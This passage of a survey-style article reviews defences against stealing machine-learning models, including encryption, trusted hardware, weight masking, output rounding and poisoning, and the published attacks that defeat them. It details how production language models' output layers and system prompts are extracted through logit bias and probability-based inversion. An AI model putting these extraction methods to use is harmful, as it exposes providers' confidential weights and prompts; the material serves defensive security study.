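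Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker requirement. Given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. For a neural network, this would hide the order of the units in a layer, which does not affect the outputs. It gives no guarantee for two models that differ on even one input. It also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden, because the obfuscated version may reveal any fact that every program of that size for the same function reveals.

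In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but the known constructions require an enormous amount of computation. A 2014 implementation of an earlier design took hours to obfuscate a program that only compared its input with a secret about two characters long. A model with millions or billions of weights is far too large to obfuscate this way.

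### Copying an obfuscated model

Even a perfect virtual black box would not stop someone from copying a model's behaviour. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original to be useful, so a customer can run it on any input and train another model on the outputs. No obfuscation can prevent this if the function can be learned from queries. Three queries would still reveal the weights of the lender's logistic regression, for example. Copying is easier with the file than through an API because no provider limits the queries.

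A competitor can copy an obfuscated program into its own product without understanding it or training anything. To prevent this, the developer has to make the program depend on something the competitor can't copy, such as a key held inside a chip.

Obfuscation can still hide a model's exact weights, which a thief could use to keep training the model for new purposes or to test it closely for traces of its training data. It can also hide the architecture, which may be the result of years of engineering, and the gradients, which show how the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Attackers use gradients to find small changes to an input that make a classifier fail.

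An attacker who has the weights can calculate a gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate it by changing one input number at a time and watching the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so each estimate takes about that many queries. If the program returns only a label, the attacker needs even slower methods. Hiding the gradient therefore makes the attack much more laborious, but still possible.

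### Model files inside apps

The simplest practical measure is to encrypt the model file before putting it in the app. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of attacks and defences for on-device models, describes Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML as working this way. The app decrypts the model when it needs it, then runs it unencrypted from memory. Decryption is quick, taking 0.02 seconds for a one-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone.

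Other measures leave the model readable but harder to interpret. The tool MACE turns a model into C++ code, so the app contains no separate model file to extract. NCNN converts models to a binary format and strips out all the text, including the names that show what each part does. MMGuard adds an extra input to the network, and the model gives wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret token through it. In each case, the app still contains the model's arithmetic, and someone patient enough can follow it.

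Many developers have used no protection. In a 2019 survey of 16,500 Android apps, Xu and colleagues found 211 deep-learning models, of which 39.2% were obfuscated and 19.2% encrypted. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 study of 46,753 apps by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, found that 41% of those using machine learning left their models unprotected. The team could extract the models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, mostly by waiting for the app to decrypt the model and reading it from memory. Their tool recovered one model that had three layers of encryption. Some developers had shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted file.

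Nayan and colleagues repeated the first part of this work on about 210,000 Android apps published from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 distinct ones, because many apps use the same model. They could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones (about 1,000), directly from the app packages. Widely shared models are therefore more often unprotected. Some of these are probably free models that nobody has a reason to hide, so the lower percentage is a better guide to how much valuable work is exposed.

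Nayan and colleagues tried to extract ten encrypted models from memory and recovered none, partly because some apps required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would run the model. These failures are weak evidence that the encryption is strong, since a thief who was a customer of the bank would already have the account. The failures do show that the attack takes manual work for each app. The researchers conclude that ordinary encryption is highly effective against large-scale theft, in which someone downloads thousands of apps and collects their models automatically. A competitor who wants one particular model can still do the manual work.

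### Keeping part of the model in a trusted area

A trusted execution environment can hide the decrypted model from the phone's owner, but on most devices it is small and has no access to the graphics chip (GPU). Running a whole network there can be up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore split models, keeping a sensitive part in the trusted environment and running the rest on the GPU, where the owner can see it. They hope an attacker will then do no better than someone who can only query the model, which is a practical version of the virtual black box.

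Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five ways of making this split in *No Privacy Left Outside*. Their attacker knows that developers usually fine-tune a public model, meaning they continue training it on private data. The attacker downloads the public model, replaces its layers with whatever the device exposes, and trains the result on a set of the protected model's answers less than 1% the size of the original training set.

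The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy for one network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The last column gives the average over 12 combinations of network and dataset, relative to an attacker who sees only the answers.

| What the trusted area holds | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet18 | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 19.88% | 1.00× |
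| The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92× |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03× |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.92% | 3.91× |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.61% | 3.76× |
| The non-linear layers, with the other weights masked | 91.58% | 4.28× |
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× |

All five splits gave the attacker most of what an unprotected model would have given. ShadowNet, the scheme with masked weights, did no better on average than no protection, and Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of those weights.

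The 19.88% accuracy for the whole model, not far above the 10% that guessing would give, makes complete shielding look stronger than it is. The attacker was allowed to collect only a small number of answers, and the owner of a phone can collect many more. Nayan and colleagues suggest that even 10,000 queries would noticeably increase a device's power consumption, so a defender might detect the attack and stop it. But an attacker working on their own phone can plug it in and disconnect it from the network.

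Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to developers training the model on private data before splitting it. By then, training has changed weights in every layer, so no partial selection of layers contains all the private information, and the amount to shield varies unpredictably. When layers of the AlexNet network were shielded from the output backwards, matching full protection on CIFAR-10 required all the computation to be in the trusted area, while 39.44% was enough on another image dataset.

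The alternative, TEESlice, separates the private part of the model before training rather than after. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, attaches small new pieces to it, and trains only those pieces on the private data. The pieces run in the trusted area, while the GPU handles the public model, which anyone could already download. The copy's average relative accuracy fell to 1.23×, and attempts at membership inference did no better than chance. TEESlice needed about a tenth of the trusted computation that the other schemes would need for the same security, with no loss of accuracy. However, a developer has to plan for it before training and can't simply apply it to a finished model.

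Developers often fine-tune language models in a similar way, by training small additions called adapters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that keeping every adapter in the trusted area causes too much traffic between that area and the GPU, so they shield only the adapters that would help a thief most. This is faster, but it exposes some privately trained weights, which TEESlice was designed to avoid.

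### Masking a small matrix

The remaining approach lets the GPU do the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. The trusted area then corrects the results.

The most secure disguise would add a random number to every weight. If W is the table of weights and R a table of random numbers of the same size, the GPU receives W + R. For an input x it returns x(W + R), and the trusted area subtracts xR to get xW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that this is secure but pointless, since computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, which the trusted area could have done itself. A useful disguise must take little computation to remove, so it has to have some structure, which an attacker may be able to find.

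The cheapest masks multiply each column of the table by a secret number and then shuffle the columns. Take a layer with two inputs and three outputs:

| Column | True weights | Secret multiplier | Masked weights | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | (6, 2) | 2nd |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | (3, 6) | 3rd |
| 3 | (2, −2) | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 1st |

For the input (2, 1), the correct outputs are 7, 4 and 2. The first is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1. The GPU sees only the masked columns in their new order and returns 1, 14 and 12. The trusted area divides these by 0.5, 2 and 3, which gives 2, 7 and 4, and then restores the original order of 7, 4 and 2.

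In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this correction takes one division per output, while the GPU does 768 multiplications for each. The multipliers and the order work like a key. Without them the masked model is useless on another device, which protects against a thief who only copies the file. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls such schemes "lock-and-key". But masked weights reveal far more than properly encrypted weights would.

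Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, noticed that neither step changes a column's direction. Multiplying (2, −2) by 0.5 makes it shorter, but it still points the same way. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions either. Suppose the public model that the developer started from has the columns (3.1, 0.9), (0.9, 2.1) and (2.0, −1.9). An attacker can compare the ratio of the second number to the first:

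| Masked column | Ratio | Closest public column | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1.00 | (2.0, −1.9), column 3 | −0.95 |
| (6, 2) | 0.33 | (3.1, 0.9), column 1 | 0.29 |
| (3, 6) | 2.00 | (0.9, 2.1), column 2 | 2.33 |

This recovers the order of the columns. To undo the multipliers, the attacker rescales each masked column to the length of the public column it matches. The first column becomes (1.95, −1.95), close to the true (2, −2). A little training on the model's answers then corrects the lengths further.

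Matching is much easier with real models because their columns have hundreds of numbers. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in direction by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). A fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its public original, while the next closest public column was 0.80 away. Their attack, ArrowMatch, worked against all five masking schemes they tested on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model, and matched over 98% of the columns correctly. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone, versus 1.70 times for an unprotected model.

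### Stronger masks and their failures

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions. It combines the layer's columns into one secret vector v and adds a different multiple of v to each column before shuffling them. If v is (4, 3) and the third column gets twice v, that column's masked form changes from (1, −1) to (9, 5). The ratio is now 0.56, so the attacker would wrongly match it to column 1.

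For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 23 for this column. The trusted area multiplies the input by v to get 11, subtracts twice that from 23 to get 1, and divides by 0.5 to get the correct output, 2. It needs to multiply by v only once for the whole layer, however many columns there are. ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's success to within about 10% of what an attacker could achieve from queries alone.

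A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this masking in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Every masked column contains some multiple of the same v, so in a table with hundreds of columns this direction accounts for most of the variation. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction of greatest variation, which in their tests was never more than 0.032 degrees from v. The attacker removes the part of each column, masked or public, that lies along that direction. For columns of 768 numbers, this leaves 767 dimensions in which to match them as before.

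The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column matches. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack took about 11.5 seconds on BERT and, unlike ArrowMatch, required no queries to the protected model.

Wang and colleagues argued that recovering ArrowCloak's weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem that underlies homomorphic encryption. Liu and colleagues found that the argument had the logic backwards. To rely on the hardness of LWE, a designer must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. Rewriting the scheme as an LWE-like equation shows at most that someone who could solve LWE could break the scheme. The equation also differs from LWE, which uses uniformly random numbers and independent errors, whereas ArrowCloak derives both from the model's weights.

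An obvious repair is to add several secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

| Secret vectors | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | Trusted computation, relative to running the protected layers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
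| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, 48% agreement is about what random guessing would produce, so 512 vectors do protect the model's behaviour. But with that many vectors, the trusted area does as much arithmetic as if it ran the protected layers itself, so the mask saves no computation.

The weakness is common to most of the cheap masks. Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes all use some combination of four operations, which they write as

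(W + S + L) D Π.

None of the four operations hides the weights well enough. S changes a small number of individual weights and leaves most of them as they were. L adds multiples of a few shared vectors, as ArrowCloak does, which affects only a few dimensions. D multiplies each column by a secret number and Π shuffles the columns, but both preserve the columns' directions.

Many schemes change the mask on a model's weights every few runs so that an attacker can't study one mask for long. This can help the attacker, who gets to see the same weights under several masks. The Collapse attack by Zhou and colleagues compares four differently masked versions of a layer to separate the mask from the weights. Against every scheme tested, the stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, compared with 91.11% when the weights were unprotected and 62.51% when the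 attacker used only queries.

LoRO was one of the schemes that failed. Xiong et al. (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that a thief would do slightly worse against it than with queries alone. Collapse, however, made copies 1.45 times as accurate as those made with queries alone, so the original security test had evidently used too weak an attack. LoRO ran only 1.49 times slower than an unprotected model, compared with 112 times slower for a model wholly inside the trusted area.

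Zhou and colleagues propose a mask that blends pairs of columns and pairs of rows. It took about as long to run as ArrowCloak, and Collapse did no better against it on average than an attacker with only queries. The copy was 31% more accurate than that baseline on one task and 22% less accurate on two others. More importantly, they tested the mask only against Collapse, which they had designed for the older schemes, and ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was built to stop. They state that they do not claim the mask is secure in general.

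All these attacks rely on the public model the developer started from. If a company trained its on-device model from scratch, an attacker would have no public columns to compare with, so the results apply less to such models. When a developer fine-tunes a public model, the private part is mainly the difference that fine-tuning made. TEESlice keeps that difference in the trusted area and has nothing to mask, so it is safer than any of the lightweight masks for a developer who can train the model that way.

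### Bringing the accelerator inside

Masks are necessary only because the GPU is outside the trusted area. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice as between slow schemes with security guarantees and efficient schemes that are insecure. If the device's AI accelerator could work inside the trusted area, the owner would never see the weights in any form.

*ASGARD* does this on existing Arm chips, the kind found in most phones, by extending the trusted area to include the chip's built-in accelerator. It reports almost no loss of speed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, adapt Arm's TrustZone, the trusted area in many phones, to run language models. Memory is a particular difficulty because keeping the weights permanently in protected memory leaves less for everything else on the phone, and loading them for each request is slow.

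These designs avoid the attacks on masks but depend entirely on the hardware for protection. The studies of masking and partial shielding all assume that the trusted area is secure, and they exclude side-channel attacks. That assumption is harder to defend for a phone than for a rented server, because the attacks that extracted keys from server chips in 2025 needed physical access, which a phone's owner already has.

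## Giving users fewer or less exact numbers

A provider that runs a model on its own servers keeps the weights from its customers and decides how much information each answer contains. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of detail for a classifier's output: the label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few categories, the probabilities of all categories, and the raw logits. A provider can also return all the numbers but round them or add noise. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that altering the output and monitoring queries were the most prominent defences.

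### Rounding the lender's answers

The lender's loan model has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. Three probabilities printed to four decimals were enough to recover these values. Suppose the lender now rounds every probability to one decimal.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | True probability | Rounded | Log-odds of the rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
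| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The same subtraction as before gives a bias of 0.41 and weights of 1.79 and −0.81, so the estimates are now off by 10% to 20%.

The attacker can remove most of this error by finding the points where the rounded answer changes. With debt held at 0, the answer switches from 0.6 to 0.7 at an income of 0.0595. The true probability there is exactly 0.65, so the log-odds are 0.619. The answer switches from 0.8 to 0.9 at an income of 0.6173, where the log-odds are 1.735. Between these two points, the log-odds rise by 1.116 and income rises by 0.558, so the weight on income is 1.116 / 0.558 = 2.00.

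The attacker finds a switching point by repeatedly testing the middle of the interval that contains it. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. Two searches on income and one on debt, about 30 queries in all, recover all three parameters to within 0.01. Rounding therefore makes the attack take ten times as many queries, but 30 is still very few.

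The lender could go further and return only "approve" or "refuse", approving whenever the probability is at least 0.5, or equivalently whenever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is at least 0. The lender then refuses an applicant with an income of 0 once debt passes 0.5, and one with an income of 1 once debt passes 2.5. The line through these two points, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, is the model's decision boundary, so the attacker can use it to predict every decision the lender will make.

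Returning only labels does hide the model's probabilities. A model with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 makes the same decisions as the original but with more extreme probabilities, and an attacker can't tell the two apart from any number of labels. This matters to a competitor who wants to set interest rates by risk, but not to one who only wants to approve the same applicants.

### Noise that averages out and noise that misleads

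A provider can easily add random noise to a confidence score, but an attacker can send the same query many times and average the answers. If the noise is typically 0.05, the average of 100 answers will typically be off by only 0.005. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) leaves random noise out of its analysis for this reason. A provider can prevent the averaging by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query.

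Noise can do more damage to a copy if the provider chooses it to mislead the student model. After each example, training moves the student's weights in the direction that would bring its answer closer to the teacher's. In prediction poisoning, which Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz proposed in 2020, the provider estimates this direction with a model of its own. It then looks for an altered answer that would move the weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the unaltered answer would produce.

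*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the released answer as a weighted average of the true scores and a set of misleading scores, the poison. Suppose the true scores for three categories are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the poison puts everything on the third. A mixture with 20% poison gives 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28. The first category still wins, so a customer who looks only at the label sees no change, but a student model trained on the scores learns to overstate the input's resemblance to the third category. A larger share of poison protects better but eventually changes the label too. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), one poisoning setting lowered the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.56% to 89.45%. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the original trial-and-error search for the poison with an algorithm that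 provably finds the best one for its objective.

An attacker who knows that the provider alters its scores can try to recover the true ones. Tang and colleagues consider an attacker who can run the provider's defence on any set of scores. The attacker builds a table of true scores and their altered versions, looks up the altered scores received from the provider, and averages all the true scores that could have produced them. This works well whenever the defence turns different true scores into different altered scores, because each altered set then has only one possible original.

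The ModelGuard-S defence gives many inputs the same answer. For each category, it keeps a list of score sets it has already released. For each new input, it returns the first set on the list that is close enough to the true scores, and adds a new set only if none is. It always uses the first match so that an input's answer doesn't change as the list grows, since a change would show the attacker that the true scores lay near the edge of a group.

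Tang and colleagues compared the defences on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. The target model classified 85.67% of images correctly. The attacker sent it up to 50,000 other images and trained a copy on the answers. The last column of the table gives the largest total change to the scores in any one answer. This total cannot exceed 2.

| Defence | Accuracy of the copy, ordinary training | Accuracy of the copy, best of 12 attacks | Largest change to the scores |
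|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 82.8% | 1.00 |
| Label only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 1.99 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% | 1.00 |

Prediction poisoning does almost nothing against an attacker who adapts to it, although it otherwise looks like the best defence in the table. Some of the adapted attacks had an unrealistic advantage, because Tang and colleagues saved computing time by searching for the original scores only near their true values, which a real thief would not know. But an older attack without this advantage still reached 80.2% against poisoning.

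ModelGuard-S protected the model about as well as returning only labels, while still giving customers usable scores. Neither defense stopped the theft, since a copy with 75% accuracy is still a good classifier. Hiding the scores lowered the accuracy of the best attacker's copy by 18 percentage points on a set of 200 bird species, but by less than two on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. The scores probably matter more for the birds because they show which species look alike.

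### Training the protected model to be hard to copy

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, replace the model itself instead of altering its answers one at a time. They train a substitute that should agree with the original on ordinary inputs but be a poor teacher. During training, a simulated attacker keeps trying to copy the substitute, and the substitute's score is

(its agreement with the original) − λ × (the simulated copy's agreement with the original),

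where λ sets how much protection counts relative to accuracy. The provider trains three such substitutes with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities.

Honest users are no worse off on the measures Cheng and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.91% to 95.46%, since an average of several models is often more accurate than one. The researchers then attacked the service with millions of artificial images. The figures below are the copied model's accuracy for one architecture.

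| What the attacker learns from | No defence | Random noise | Prediction poisoning | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 87.4% | 84.3% | 78.1% | 40.7% |
| Labels only | 84.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 71.0% |

Anyone who receives probabilities can pick out the largest and ignore the rest, so a provider should plan for whichever of the two figures in each column is better for the attacker. By that measure, prediction poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy by about three points, and MISLEADER lowered it by about 16. MISLEADER's advantage is still substantial, but much smaller than a reader would expect from the 47 points in the top row. Cheng and colleagues left to future work any test against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts the copying method to it.

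For language models, a student model can learn from the teacher's logits as well as its text. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove whatever the logits reveal beyond the correct next token. They want to minimise the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), which measures how much the logits Z reveal about the preceding text X once the correct next token Y is known. Because they can't compute this quantity for a real model, they train a matrix that multiplies the logits. The training favours matrices that keep the correct token likely and turn a simulated student's learning direction away from the true one.

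On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the protection lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. It lowered the accuracy of a student with three billion weights, trained on both worked solutions and the teacher's logits, from 50.8% to 44.0%. The same student reached 49.4% from the worked solutions alone, so an attacker who noticed the problem could drop the logits and end up only 1.4 points below the result with unprotected ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the student scored 68.4% without logits, 73.1% with the original ones and 71.7% with the protected ones, so the protected logits still raised its score by 3.3 points.

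Fang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to undo the multiplication by the matrix M. They prove that this multiplication never adds information to the logits, but it need not remove any. Almost any matrix of the kind they use has an inverse, so someone who knew M could recover the original logits. The defence therefore depends on keeping M secret, which is weaker protection than removing the information.

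### MemGuard and the labels it left alone

In 2019 Jinyuan Jia and colleagues published MemGuard, a defence against membership inference. Attackers often train a classifier to recognise the confidence scores that a model gives to its own training examples. MemGuard adds a small amount of carefully chosen noise to the scores so that such a classifier can no longer tell whether an example was in the training data. The noise never changes which category comes first, so customers lose no accuracy. The attacks tested in the paper did little better than guessing when enough noise was allowed.

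In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues got around MemGuard by using only the model's labels and ignoring its scores. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so a model usually gives a photograph it was trained on the same label after a slight shift or blur. If a model correctly labels 17 of 18 altered versions of one photograph but only 11 of 18 versions of another, the first photograph is more likely to have been in the training data. MemGuard doesn't change any labels, so it cannot affect this test.

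The attack takes more queries than one that reads scores, but it often worked about as well. Choquette-Choo and colleagues called defences like MemGuard "confidence masking" and found that only two changes to training, differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights, stopped all their attacks. MemGuard hid evidence of membership only in the confidence scores, so the model's behaviour still contained it.

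### Recovering weights from bends in the boundary

Cryptographers have tried to calculate a network's weights from its answers, a more ambitious goal than copying its behaviour. Their method relies on ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each hidden unit. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off, which makes the output bend. Each bend reveals something about one unit's weights.

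The first attacks needed exact numerical outputs. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov introduced the modern version of these attacks in 2020. Their attack efficiently found each unit's weights up to a possible change of sign, but finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the size of the network. In 2024 other researchers found a much faster way to do this.

Returning only labels hides a network's numerical outputs and the bends in them, but the decision boundary can also bend where a hidden unit switches on. For example, a network with two inputs, x and y, might label a point "A" if y is greater than ReLU(x − 1), and "B" otherwise. The boundary is flat, along y = 0, until x reaches 1, and then it climbs. An attacker who sees only labels can trace the boundary and find the corner at x = 1, where the hidden unit switches on. Cryptographers published the first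 labels-only attack later in 2024, and in 2025 a team including Carlini described one whose running time grows only polynomially.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) identifies an exception in deep networks, where some units are switched on for practically every input and so never produce a bend. Ignoring these units ruins the reconstruction of later layers, but waiting for one to switch off can take exponentially many queries. The paper also shows how to work out such a unit's effect from bends in the next layer.

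Some steps of earlier demonstrations on trained networks also used information from inside the target. In September 2026, the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, extracted whole trained networks using only labels in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The targets classified small images of handwritten digits or clothing, and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that are almost never active, with errors in the hidden units' weights of less than one part in 100,000. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, although these inputs were random noise, not real images.

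The attack rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker knows the number of layers and the number of units in each.
- The attacker may send any numbers as input, including ones that no camera would produce.
- The target computes with high precision.
- Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and uses ReLU.

The attack also takes many queries, even for models that a student could train in minutes. Stealing the smaller networks, which have about 13,500 weights, took 5.3 billion queries. The larger ones have only about 500 more weights but took 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, the attacks would take two months and more than three years. At a hundredth of a cent per query, they would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million.

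In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up the step of the method that sorts the bends by the unit that caused them. Sorting 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They also extended the method to convolutional layers, recovering those of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone with about two billion queries in under 13 hours. Convolutional layers reuse the same few weights across the whole image, which gives the attacker many chances to observe each one.

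Larger networks remain difficult to extract. Biswas and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers using access to the targets' internal values, which no customer would have. Even so, their copies agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Nobody has come close to extracting a modern language model this way. But the results show that withholding the scores doesn't in principle hide the weights, so a provider that returns only labels is relying on attackers being unable to make enough queries.

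Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu proposed a defence in 2025 that leaves the answers unchanged. The attack has to tell the units of a layer apart, so they add a term to the training objective that makes the units' weights more similar. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the trained network runs as fast as before. The attacks they tried succeeded on unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours but failed on protected ones even after much longer runs. Those attacks predate the 2026 improvements, and an attacker who knows of the defence might treat a group of nearly identical units as one. This might produce a copy that behaves almost the same, though it would not recover the exact weights.

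### What a language model's logits reveal

Language models leak part of their structure in a much simpler way, through their logits. The model computes these numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying its final hidden state by a table of weights called the output layer. Because the vocabulary is usually far larger than the hidden state, the logits are highly redundant.

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Its output layer computes the five logits as h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂, 2h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. Three prompts give these results:

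| Hidden state (not visible) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 4 |

Each number in the bottom row is twice the one in the top row minus the one in the middle row. Any further prompt would give a row that also combines the top two, with different multipliers. No matter how many lists of logits the attacker collects, at most two are independent, which means the table has a rank of at most two. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore work out that the hidden state has two numbers. The attacker can also recover the output layer, up to a change of coordinates that mixes h₁ and h₂.

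Two teams showed in March 2024 that this works on commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues recovered the output layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the hidden state size of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering the model's whole output layer would cost less than $2,000. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta independently estimated the size at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

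Showing only a model's top answers protects little if customers can influence which answers are at the top. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of only the top five tokens, not the full list of logits. But it also let customers raise or lower the logit of any token, a feature called logit bias that developers use to encourage or ban certain words. An attacker could raise a token's logit by a known amount to push it into the top five, read its probability, and correct for the increase. Repeating this for other tokens filled in the rest of the list.

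OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities its API returns. This made the attack much more expensive but still possible. An attacker can raise a token's logit step by step until the model chooses that token, and the total increase shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The attack exposed only one layer, which is a small part of a large model's weights. The main harm is that competitors learn the model's width, which companies keep confidential because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

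By 2025 the main providers had different policies. OpenAI returned the probabilities of up to 20 top tokens for many models, but not for its reasoning models. Google offered a similar list for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's API returned no token probabilities. Customers use these numbers to spot answers the model is unsure of and to compare possible answers, and both tasks are harder without them.

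### Prompts in the probabilities

Token probabilities can also reveal an application's system prompt. An instruction to answer as a pirate, for example, makes "Arr" a likely first word whatever the user asks. Smaller shifts in the probabilities of thousands of other tokens carry information about the rest of the prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), John Morris, Wenting Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities of the single token that follows it. It recovered 27% of prompts word for word from Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights. A 2025 method by Murtaza Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities from several tokens in a row and raised exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one test. Several full lists of probabilities would normally be too much data to process, but each list contains no more independent numbers than the model's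 hidden state, so the researchers could compress them heavily without losing information.

Showing probabilities for only the few most likely tokens makes this attack harder, unless a feature such as logit bias lets the user reconstruct the full list. Returning only text hides the probabilities, but a user can still estimate those of the more likely tokens by asking the same question many times and counting how often each one appears.

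### The limits of watching queries

A provider might give exact answers and look for customers whose queries resemble an attack, instead of making every answer worse. Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer showed in 2021 that a sufficiently careful attacker can make this kind of detection impossible for some kinds of model. Their "covert learning" lets an attacker learn a function by querying it, while an observer who sees every query and answer finds out nothing about what the attacker has learned.

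The disguise depends on learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem closely related to the learning-with-errors problem behind homomorphic encryption. Someone picks a secret string of bits, such as 101, and publishes many random strings of the same length. Each is published with an extra bit that indicates whether the number of positions where both it and the secret have a 1 is odd or even, but a few of these extra bits are deliberately wrong. For long strings, cryptographers assume that nobody can efficiently find the secret, or even distinguish the extra bits from coin flips. A covert attacker uses such data to make useful queries look random, and keeps the secret because it is needed to interpret the answers.

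Karchmer applied this to model extraction in a paper presented in 2023. He required a defence that only observes queries to let honest customers use the model freely and to catch attackers before they can reconstruct it. He proved that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, if LPN is hard even for algorithms that run for a very long (subexponential) time. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above some figure, and many lending models take this form.

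The proof holds only if the assumption about LPN is right, and even then providers have several defences. A provider can still catch attackers who don't disguise their queries, and no one has reported a real theft that used covert learning. It can cap the number of queries or check who its customers are, though either measure would turn some honest customers away. It can also go back to altering the answers, which the theorem does not cover.

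The theorem also depends on what honest queries look like. The original disguise makes an attacker's queries resemble random bits, and Karchmer extended it to some other patterns, but only for much simpler models. If a service's customers send photos of birds, random pixels would look suspicious. An attacker would need useful queries that also pass for ordinary photos, and neither paper shows how to make them.

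## Rewriting or withholding text to prevent copying

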